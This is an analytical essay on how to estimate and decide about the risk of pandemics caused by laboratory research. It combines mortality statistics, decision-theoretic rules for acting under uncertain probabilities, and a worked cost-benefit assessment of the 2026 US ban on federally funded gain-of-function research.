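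The power law itself is uncertain. The standard error of *ξ* is 0.52, so values below 1 are plausible. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the same 72 epidemics about as well and always has a finite mean. When he drew artificial epidemics from it, their graphs showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean.

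Corral's curve still implies a high mean, about 25 million deaths per epidemic, but more than half of that comes from impossible epidemics that would kill more than 7.7 billion people. Capping each epidemic at 7.7 billion deaths lowers the mean to about 14 million.

| Method, using the same 72 epidemics | Mean deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 4.9 million |
| Simple average without the Black Death | 3 million |
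| Cirillo and Taleb's power law, limited by population | 7 million |
| Corral's log-normal, limited by population | about 14 million |

The simple average is probably too low whichever of the two curves is right. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) extends the argument to the single-number forecasts that many research groups published early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Those forecasts left out the extreme outcomes that matter most for precaution.

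### Deaths a year from natural pandemics

Modellers can simulate many disasters instead of fitting a curve to the few known ones. Insurers have long done this for earthquakes and floods, but public health researchers seldom have. Most work on extreme epidemics has come from outside public health, including Cirillo and Taleb's paper and one by Marani and colleagues in 2021. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year, in which new viruses emerged, spread and met different responses. In these simulations, respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, and a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 had a 2% to 3% chance of starting in any year.

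Most simulated pandemic deaths came from events worse than COVID-19, which directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021. If every pandemic at least that bad killed exactly 12 million, a 2.5% yearly chance would account for an average of only 300,000 deaths a year. Smaller pandemics would have to occur at least every five or six years to account for the rest of the simulated average, which is far more often than they do.

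Madhav and colleagues did not publish a margin of error for their average of 2.5 million, because the one they could calculate reflected only random variation in the simulation and would have looked too precise. They regard the average as a lower bound, since they left out many diseases and all laboratory accidents. The death tolls of the largest simulated pandemics are the least certain, because governments might take drastic measures that save many lives, or societies might collapse and many more people might die.

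Their average can be compared with the laboratory estimates. Fouchier argued that the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature, where influenza pandemics have arisen about every 30 years. The expected deaths below are for six laboratories, about the number he said were doing the ferret work.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected deaths a year from six laboratories | Share of 2.5 million |
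|---|---|---|
| Fouchier's, with 20 million deaths in a pandemic | 0.004 | Almost nothing |
| The same, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is wrong | 12 | 0.0005% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest | 12,000 | 0.5% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest | 9.6 million | Nearly 400% |

The highest estimate is hard to believe because it requires the worst value at every step. On the lowest estimate, Fouchier is right that nature is by far the greater danger. But closing the six laboratories would not make a natural pandemic less likely, so the research would still have to achieve enough to justify the 12,000 deaths.

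## Choosing when the estimates disagree

Even after reading every estimate of laboratory risk, a regulator must approve the work, restrict it or stop it. The standard method is to weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best expected value. This requires a single probability for each outcome, but the estimates from scientists who argued over the ferret experiments differed by a factor of millions. Expected utility theory is the general form of this method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of rational choice and lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it.

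### The case for expected value

In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen compares a charity that is certain to save one life with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The risky charity will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people on average, so a donor who maximises expected value chooses it. The usual defence is that such choices save more lives in the long run. If a thousand donors all give to charities like the risky one, about ten gifts will succeed and save about 10,000 people, compared with 1,000 if every donor chooses the certain option.

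Bradley Monton, another philosopher, objects that people live only once and make too few choices for their gains and losses to average out. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) replies that this may be a good reason for caution about one's own life, but that the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that when thinking about a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

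These arguments are stronger for road safety than for pandemics. A country has thousands of dangerous junctions, so a transport ministry soon learns whether its spending works. Pandemics are too rare for officials to learn this way.

A better argument for spending on pandemic prevention does not depend on averaging the estimates. Suppose $10 million prevents 30 expected deaths if spent on laboratory safety and 10 if spent on roads. An official who chooses roads because the result is more certain is accepting 20 extra expected deaths. That might be defensible, but the official should have to say what the certainty is worth.

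### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Maximising expected value leads to strange choices when the chance is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay Pascal's wallet with extra days of happy life. Pascal values the money in the wallet at one happy day, and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is

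1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 days,

so he hands over the wallet.

Earlier in the conversation, when the mugger offered to repay him in money, Pascal gave a good answer, which was that a larger repayment was less likely to arrive. If his credence always fell faster than the promise grew, no promise would be worth the wallet. But a person who tries to keep an open mind may not be able to lower their credence that fast for every number the mugger can name.

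*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) sets the mugging in a pub and makes the threat a disease. A stranger warns Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a pathogen that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal should buy him a pint.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues for treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Proposed cut-offs differ widely. According to the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which sensible people ignore. His contemporary, the mathematician Condorcet, chose 1 in 144,768 for similar reasons. Monton's cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he allows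 other people to choose differently within reason.

### The price of ignoring small chances

A probability cut-off makes people indifferent to changes that plainly matter. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who ignores all chances below a certain size will not care whether a risk below the cut-off is small or much smaller, or whether its outcome is bad or much worse. A regulator using Buffon's cut-off would pay nothing to reduce a yearly pandemic risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in a million.

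Whether a risk falls below the cut-off also depends on how people describe the event. The chance of a pandemic starting next year may be well above the cut-off, while the chance of one starting between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon is far below it. Someone who ignored the risk in each hour separately would ignore the risk for the whole year. Applying the cut-off to the combined chance of all the worst outcomes solves this problem but not every other. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the idea leads either to choices much like Pascal's or to circular preferences.

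*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem goes beyond cut-offs. Suppose you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of a stupendously long life, so you will almost certainly die that night.

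Beckstead and Thomas find fault with all three responses to a series of trades that each offer a larger prize at a slightly lower probability. A reckless person accepts every trade. A timid person refuses at least one, and so believes that no prize, however large, could make up for that slight loss of probability. Anyone else must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

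Timidity can mean rejecting the result of a series of clear improvements, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a timid health minister prefers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9% chance of saving any number at all. The 10% chance consists of a likely part of 9.9% and an unlikely part of 0.1%. A change that makes the likely part save ten times as many people and the unlikely part save one person fewer is clearly an improvement. After a thousand such changes, the unlikely part saves nobody, leaving a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of people. The minister still prefers the original plan, although every change was an improvement.

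Timidity can also make a decision depend on things nobody can affect. If the total value of the world has an upper limit, relieving poverty today is worth less when a great deal of good happened long ago in another galaxy. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt, and concludes that it is more plausible to accept the gamble. He calls this position fanaticism, the view that for any certain good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain good. Most people find that absurd, but Wilkinson doubts their intuitions because in one experiment people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

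### Whether pandemic risk is that small

The dispute over fanaticism would matter a great deal to pandemic policy if the case for precaution depended on very small probabilities like those in Pascal's wager. The table gives the cumulative chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic across 30 laboratories over ten years, or 300 laboratory-years.

| Estimate | One laboratory, one year | 30 laboratories, ten years |
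|---|---|---|
| Fouchier's | 1 in 33 billion | 1 in 110 million |
| Fouchier's, with a 1 in 10 chance that he is wrong | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest | 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |

Only the first row's total is even roughly tiny in the relevant sense, and that risk, one escape in 33 billion years, is still about 60,000 times Monton's cut-off. The other totals are ordinary risks of a size that people insure against.

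Buffon's cut-off is more troublesome, because a laboratory with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 falls below it. If a thousand such laboratories each had their own regulator, every regulator could ignore the danger, even though the laboratories together would have about a 39% chance of causing a pandemic within 50 years. In a similar example from Kosonen, many asteroid defences each have a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid, so their operators do nothing, and the asteroid hits the Earth although the defences together would probably have stopped it.

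A regulator might answer that closing one laboratory makes only a tiny difference. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes small probabilities from small differences in probability, and mentions engineered pandemics as one example. If natural pandemics have a 2.5% chance of starting each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 22.4%. A laboratory with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to that. Closing it would slightly reduce the chance of an outcome that is not remote, and nearly every practical decision about risk has this form. Tarsney shows that two theories designed to avoid fanaticism, a limit on value and a cut-off for extreme outcomes, do not always do so in such cases. He suggests that rational people may sometimes have no settled preference between the gamble and the sure thing.

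Pandemics also differ from the mugging because the mugger can promise any number of days, while a virus can kill no more people than are alive. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures come from accident records and past epidemics, so a regulator can check and revise them, whereas the mugger offers only his word. Counting future generations makes the case more like Pascal's. Tarsney cites Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread among the stars could support 10⁵² lives. Someone who accepts Fouchier's figure but still wants to ban the research because extinction would prevent those lives needs to defend fanaticism, while someone who believes the lower rows of the table does not.

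### Ellsberg's urns

Even when no probability is tiny, it may be unclear which one to use. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls. One has 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You win $100 for guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture.

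A person might rather bet on a draw from an urn known to hold half red and half black balls than on a draw from an urn with an unknown mix of the two, whichever color they bet on. No single set of probabilities fits that preference. The person seems to think that red and black each have a chance below 0.5 in the unknown urn, but the two chances must add up to 1. This dislike of unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. An official who spends more to prevent a laboratory pandemic than a natural one may be showing it if the best guess of the probability is the same for both.

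Critics regard avoiding the unknown urn as a mistake. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that you can toss a coin to choose your colour, which gives you a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Avoiding the urn can also mean turning down a certain profit. Suppose you believe that between 40 and 60 of its 100 balls are red, and you judge each bet by its worst case. A ticket that pays $100 for red is then worth $40 to you, and so is a ticket for black. If someone offers you the red ticket for $45, and later the black ticket for $45, you refuse both, although together they cost $90 and are certain to pay $100.

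The second criticism applies only to someone who considers each offer alone, because anyone who considered both together would see the sure profit. Governments often consider risks separately. One department might assume a credence of 0.9 in a laboratory origin when it writes laboratory rules, while another assumes a credence of 0.9 in natural spillover when it regulates markets. Each department is cautious, but no single belief about the origin justifies both sets of rules.

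Ambiguity aversion has defenders too. Ellsberg reported that several decision theorists stood by their choices after he pointed out the conflict with the accepted axioms. They treated a known chance of 0.5 differently from a 0.5 that reflected only ignorance, and it is hard to show that this is always unreasonable.

### Three accident rates

The main rules for deciding when probabilities are unknown are easiest to compare on a single problem. A regulator can leave a laboratory's rules alone, tighten them or stop its work. An escape that started a pandemic would kill 20 million people. The yearly probability of such an escape could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, both from Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, or 1 in a million, which is roughly what Fouchier's estimate becomes if there is a 1% chance that he is wrong. Suppose that tighter rules prevent nine accidents in ten but hinder research that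 would save 500 lives a year, and that stopping the work loses research that would save 2,000. These last three figures are invented, and 2,000 lives a year is a high figure for a single laboratory. The table gives expected deaths a year, including the people whom the lost research would have saved.

| | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present rules | 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
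| Tighten the rules | 502 | 700 | 2,500 |
| Stop the work | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

**Expected value** requires a credence for each rate. Because the losses rise in proportion to the rate, only the average rate, weighted by those credences, matters. Keeping the present rules is best if the average is below 1 in 36,000, tightening them is best from there to about 1 in 1,300, and stopping is best above that. A sceptic who gives 97% credence to the lowest rate and 3% to the highest has an average of about 1 in 32,000 and should tighten the rules. Someone would need more than 70% credence in the highest rate to justify stopping.

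**Maxmin expected utility** is a rule for decision-makers who cannot settle on one set of credences (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989). They keep a set of probability distributions, calculate each option's expected utility under every one, and choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. For losses, that means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the regulator's set includes certainty that the highest rate is correct, the worst-case expected losses are 20,000, 2,500 and 2,000, and the regulator stops the work.

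Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from assumptions about preferences, and Raiffa's coin helps explain the most distinctive one. In expected utility theory, a person who is indifferent between two bets must value a coin toss between them the same as either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow the person to prefer the coin toss, because it reduces the uncertainty. They keep a weaker form of the requirement, in which mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportion, never changes which one the person prefers.

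The rule takes the worst case only among the probability distributions the regulator considers reasonable, so it need not assume the worst imaginable state of the world. Suppose the regulator considers any probability from 5% to 50% reasonable for the highest rate, with the rest on the lowest. The worst-case expected losses are then about 10,000 for keeping the current rules, 1,500 for tightening them and 2,000 for stopping, so the regulator tightens them. The decision therefore depends heavily on which distributions the regulator includes, much as it depended before on the choice of a single probability.

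Under **minimax regret**, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the regulator chooses the option whose largest regret across the possible accident rates is smallest. An option's regret at a given accident rate is its loss minus the smallest loss that any option would give at that rate.

| Regret | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present rules | 0 | 1,300 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
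| Tighten the rules | 482 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Stop the work | 1,980 | 1,300 | 0 | 1,980 |

Tightening is clearly the strongest option overall because it is never far from the best choice, while stopping gives up a lot of research if accidents turn out to be very rare.

One weakness of the rule is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan that would lose 400 lives a year at the highest rate and 10,000 at the other two. Its largest regret is 9,980, so the regulator rejects it. But it lowers the best possible loss at the highest rate from 2,000 to 400, which raises tightening's largest regret to 2,100. The regulator now chooses stopping, whose largest regret is still 1,980. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding hopeless proposals to the list.

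**Robust decision making** starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out for the RAND Corporation in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test a plan under many combinations of assumptions, usually by computer, and look for those in which it does badly. They revise the plan to do better in those cases and test it again, hoping to find one that does tolerably well under all the combinations instead of best under one.

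If a tolerable plan is one whose regret never exceeds 1,000 lives a year, tightening is tolerable at all three rates, and each of the other options is tolerable at only one. The analysts would then vary the other assumptions. If tighter rules prevented only half of all accidents, tightening would lose 10,500 lives a year at the highest rate, compared with 2,000 for stopping. Tightening is tolerable at that rate only if the rules prevent at least seven accidents in eight. The regulator could therefore tighten the rules now, have inspectors record near misses to monitor how well the rules work, and stop the work if the rules prove much less effective than that.

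The method doesn't assign probabilities, but the analysts still choose which assumptions to test and what counts as tolerable. If the limit is 400 lives instead of 1,000, no option stays within it at all three accident rates. Leaving out an accident rate as too far-fetched in effect gives it a probability of zero.

### Precaution on both sides

Many people would appeal to the precautionary principle instead of doing these calculations. In its strong form, it requires governments to act against a possible serious harm even when the evidence is uncertain and the action is costly. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that this rules out every option, because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. A ban on a pesticide, for example, may protect wildlife but let malaria spread. He argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice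 some of the risks and overlook the others.

In pandemic research, for example, the principle forbids an experiment because it might release a dangerous virus, but also forbids stopping the experiment because that might leave the world without a vaccine or a warning when a similar virus emerges from animals.

The invented losses already have this problem. The 2,000 lives lost by stopping the work correspond to a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that the research would prevent a pandemic with 20 million deaths. If the estimates of that chance also ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, stopping could lead to as many as 20,000 deaths a year, the same as the worst case for keeping the present rules. Tightening gives up a quarter of the research, so its worst case is 7,000 deaths, 5,000 from lost research and 2,000 from accidents. The maxmin regulator chose to stop the work because the example treated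 only the chance of an accident as uncertain. When the benefit of the research is uncertain too, the same regulator tightens the rules.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel defends the precautionary principle and argues that a precaution must be proportionate to the threat. He gives two tests for proportionality. Under the consistency test, the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also forbid it. Under the efficiency test, officials should prefer the least costly precaution that passes the first test.

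If officials want to prevent anything that could conceivably start a pandemic, stopping the laboratory fails the consistency test, because losing its research could conceivably lead to one. If they act only on dangers with a documented mechanism, laboratory accidents still qualify, since researchers have caught SARS at work and passed it on. Stopping then passes the test if nobody can document how losing this research would lead to a pandemic. Tightening precautions also passes, and the efficiency test favours it if it removes enough of the danger.

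This answers Sunstein's charge that the principle always contradicts itself. But much still depends on the standard of evidence. Requiring documented harm favors counting the risks of research over its benefits, because an accident leaves patients and records, while a pandemic that research prevented leaves nothing to document. Officials could also choose a standard that excludes a risk they would rather not discuss, so they should set it before they see which risks meet it.

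### When the rules agree

All these rules pick the same option when it is best at every accident rate that anyone takes seriously. Tightening has the smallest loss at every rate between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 1,500, so if everyone accepted that range, nobody would need to choose a rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's worst case. A regulator can defend an objectively rational choice to anyone who accepts the set, but a choice that is only subjectively rational also depends on the regulator's attitude to uncertainty.

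The next table varies only the accident rates that the regulator considers. The regulator gives each rate equal credence when calculating expected value, and allows for certainty in any one of them when using maxmin.

| Rates considered | Expected value | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Regret of 1,000 at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million only | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep or tighten |
| Also 1 in 10,000 | Tighten | Tighten | Tighten | Tighten |
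| Also 1 in 1,000 | Tighten | Stop | Tighten | Tighten |
| Also 1 in 100 | Stop | Stop | Stop | No option passes |

The rules disagree in the third row, where maxmin depends only on the worst case. In the fourth row, a single extreme estimate pushes the first three rules towards stopping. A person using expected value can give that estimate less weight without excluding it. For example, with a credence of 1% in a rate of 1 in 100, and the rest shared equally among the other three rates, tightening is again the best choice. A maxmin regulator can also limit the estimate's influence by admitting only probability distributions that give it a low credence. Minimax regret does not use credences, so a regulator who follows it has to include the estimate fully or exclude it. Anyone who persuades such a regulator to admit one more alarming scenario may determine the decision.

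Expected value is the better rule when people can defend a rough average of the estimates, as they probably can for accident rates. But the average may be little more than a guess, and a regulator who is unsure of it should check whether a different average would change the choice. In this example, tightening is best for any average between 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 1,300, a 27-fold range. The estimates for laboratory accidents differ by more than that, so some regulators will have to choose a decision rule as well as a rate.

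## A decision worked through: funding experiments that may enhance pathogens

Since 2014 the United States government has had five different policies on funding experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. The latest comes closest to a ban. Judging whether it is a good policy requires an estimate of how likely it is that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, a forecast, an estimate of harm, and a rule for acting when the estimates disagree.

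### Five answers since 2014

The argument began over publishing the two papers on H5N1 in ferrets. Government advisers first recommended that journals print them with some details removed. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the advisers then had to choose between full publication and none.

The 2014 pause on work with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses shifted the debate to funding. Officials also asked researchers funded by other sources to stop voluntarily. Lipsitch and Inglesby reported that about 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) might fall under the pause. Vaccine development and disease surveillance continued.

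In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for judging such experiments one by one. Klotz and Koblentz thought its principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. In May 2024 the Biden White House extended special reviews to more studies, though its rules were narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

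The 2024 policy pleased people who usually disagree. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter control, gave it an A minus. His main complaint was that the public would not see details of the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, also praised the policy but said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

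President Trump's executive order of May 2025 told agencies to suspend work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a new policy. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts called its wording vague and too broad. NIH suspended 40 projects, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, and others studied antibodies without using a pathogen directly.

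### What the 2026 policy bans

On 28 July 2026 the government released the replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- a more harmful agent, including any "mirror" organism built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses
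- an agent that disrupts useful immune responses or defeats a vaccine
- resistance to treatments, or an ability to escape detection
- greater stability, transmissibility or ability to spread
- a change in the species or tissues that the agent infects
- a human, animal or plant population that is more susceptible to the agent
- the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent

The work must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle. This policy applies to any microbe that can cause disease in people, animals or plants, whereas earlier policies relied on lists of agents.

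A single independent body will review projects that could have one of these outcomes. Its members will come from fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement, and it must publish their names. Its job is to make sure that projects do not become dangerous gain-of-function research. It cannot approve such research on the grounds that the benefits are large.

Researchers must assess whether each proposal involves restricted research and attest to the result in writing. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Anyone whose project may have become restricted research must stop work at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for new federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

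The U.S. Government policy also ends federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern". These include China, so NIH could no longer support work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, as it once did through the EcoHealth Alliance. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work, because stopping it would require new legislation, but institutions with federal grants must report any such work they host. Federal money can still fund purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

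One footnote makes it hard to predict which experiments the ban will cover. It says that some research will contribute to vaccines and treatments, and that officials should weigh this benefit against the possible harm to society. An official could read that as permission to exempt a valuable experiment, or as a comment that doesn't change the ban.

### Reactions and the missing guidance

Reardon (2026) reports in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the wording would complicate matters. Lipsitch said officials might apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought its purpose was "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. In 2024 both had broadly approved of the government's policy.

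Gronvall also objected that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. The policy partly allows for this, since it covers outcomes that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those that are possible but highly unlikely. But reasonable experts will disagree about which outcomes meet that threshold, and a researcher who faces a five-year penalty has good reason to avoid even borderline experiments.

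The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Infection-control specialists were divided, and one of them, Brenna Doran, asked in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has a good answer, that agencies had been judging the safety of research they wanted to fund. That is a reason for an independent reviewer, but not for a ban.

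Agencies had until 17 November, 120 days from 20 July, to publish guidance on applying the policy. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, listed no guidance from NIH. Another passage of the policy allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027, so agencies could argue that they are not late. The suspended projects must wait until NIH sets its requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

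### Deaths averted and benefits lost

Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how many deaths it would prevent and how many the research would have prevented. The calculation below uses these assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of laboratory-caused pandemics before 2000 | Equivalent to half an event in 50 years | Judgement |
| Period of observation | 20 years, to the end of 2019 | Choice of period |
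| Credence in a laboratory origin for COVID-19 | 0.1 or 0.9 | The two sides of the dispute |
| Deaths in a pandemic of either origin | 10 million | Round figure, below COVID-19's estimated toll |
| Yearly chance of a natural pandemic | 2.5% | Middle of the range that Madhav and colleagues simulated |
| Share of laboratory risk that the ban removes | Half | Invented |
| Benefit of the banned research | Fewer deaths from natural pandemics | Simplification |

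A disputed pandemic counts as a fraction *p* of an event, so the yearly chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic is (0.5 + *p*)/70. The expected deaths each year are then

at *p* = 0.1: 0.6/70 × 10 million ≈ 86,000

at *p* = 0.9: 1.4/70 × 10 million = 200,000.

A ban that halves the risk averts about 43,000 deaths a year at the lower credence and 100,000 at the higher one. Natural pandemics cause 250,000 expected deaths a year, based on a 2.5% annual chance of 10 million deaths.

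If the banned research would have cut that natural toll by 10%, saving 25,000 lives a year, the ban is worthwhile at either credence. If the research would have cut the toll by half, the ban is a mistake at either credence. The decision depends on COVID-19's origin only if the research would have cut the toll by between 17% (43,000 out of 250,000) and 40% (100,000 out of 250,000).

### How much risk a funding ban removes

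Half is probably too optimistic. The share of the risk that the ban removes is the product of three other shares:

- the share of the danger that comes from enhancing pathogens, as opposed to collecting or culturing natural ones
- the share of that work that depends on American federal money
- the share of the federally funded work that would stop, as opposed to finding another funder or moving abroad

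If these three factors were, for illustration, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the ban would remove a tenth of the risk. If each were about 0.8, it would remove about half. In Weissman's hypothesis, the work went ahead after an American agency had refused to fund it. Someone convinced by him has a strong reason to fear this kind of research, but also a reason to doubt that withholding American money would stop it.

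The next table repeats the calculation for a ban that removes a tenth of the risk, and for a more sceptical forecaster whose starting estimate is 0.05 events in 50 years. The last column gives the range of benefits for which the decision depends on the outbreak's origin.

| Starting rate | Laboratory risk removed | Deaths averted a year, *p* = 0.1 | Deaths averted a year, *p* = 0.9 | Cut in the natural toll for which the origin matters |
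|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 events in 50 years | Half | 43,000 | 100,000 | 17% to 40% |
| 0.5 events in 50 years | A tenth | 8,600 | 20,000 | 3.4% to 8% |
| 0.05 events in 50 years | Half | 11,000 | 68,000 | 4.3% to 27% |
| 0.05 events in 50 years | A tenth | 2,100 | 14,000 | 0.9% to 5.4% |

The sceptic needs evidence ten times as strong to reach a credence of 0.9, so the lower end of each range is the relevant one for most sceptics.

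A ban could even increase the risk. If a third of the work moved to laboratories three times as dangerous and the rest stopped, the total risk would stay the same. If more than a third moved, it would rise.

### Which inputs matter

The figure of 10 million deaths does not affect the percentages, because it multiplies the laboratory and natural tolls equally. But if laboratory pandemics killed twice as many people as natural ones, every percentage in the last column would double.

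The other inputs combine into a simple formula. Let *s* be the share of the natural toll that the research would prevent, and *f* the share of the laboratory risk that the ban removes. The ban breaks even when *f*(0.5 + *p*)/70 = 0.025*s*. For someone who starts with half an event in 50 years, the decision threshold is therefore

*p* = 1.75 × *s*/*f* − 0.5.

If the research would cut the natural toll by 5% (*s* = 0.05) and the ban would remove a tenth of the laboratory risk (*f* = 0.1), the threshold is 0.375. An official whose credence in a laboratory origin is above that should support the ban. When *s* is less than about 0.29 times *f*, the threshold is below zero and the ban is better whatever the origin. When *s* is more than about 0.86 times *f*, funding the work is better whatever the origin.

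Cutting *f* from a half to a tenth divides the deaths averted by five. Raising the credence from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies them by 2.3 for the first forecaster and 6.3 for the sceptic. The effectiveness of the ban therefore affects the first forecaster's estimate more than the origin does, but affects the sceptic's slightly less.

The calculation uses a natural toll of 250,000 at both credences, although a higher credence in a leak should lower the natural rate. If that rate is estimated from 200 years of experience, raising the credence from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the rate from 2.5% to 2.1% and raises the upper limit from 40% to about 48%.

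Accident records provide a check that does not depend on COVID-19. On the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, six laboratories doing the ferret work would cause 6,000 expected deaths a year if a pandemic killed 10 million. Preventing a tenth of those deaths would save 600 lives, only 0.24% of the natural toll. The estimate of 86,000 is higher partly because it covers every kind of research in every laboratory, but it also depends on a prior that nobody can check. An official who trusts the accident records more should support the ban only if the benefits of the research are tiny.

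### Evidence on the benefits

Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that it helps scientists design vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve. The best example is the ferret work, which proved that a few mutations could let H5N1 spread between ferrets. Nobody could have proved this definitively without making such a virus.

It is harder to show that this knowledge has saved lives. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued in 2014 that the experiments had not visibly influenced preparations for an H5N1 pandemic, since some countries were already stockpiling vaccines. At least one prominent expert who had doubted that H5N1 was a major threat still thought the question was unsettled after the experiments, because ferrets are an imperfect model of people.

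Health officials might also use the mutations found in these experiments to decide which animal viruses need a vaccine. Lipsitch and Inglesby called lists of these mutations unreliable, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus. One listed mutation caused alarm when it appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic influenza virus, but it did not make that virus more transmissible or virulent. They added that nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance.

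Although Lipsitch and Inglesby were campaigning for the pause, readers can check these arguments for themselves. But the lack of a success is weak evidence, because the influenza work has not had a real test. A coronavirus caused the only pandemic that has begun since the ferret experiments.

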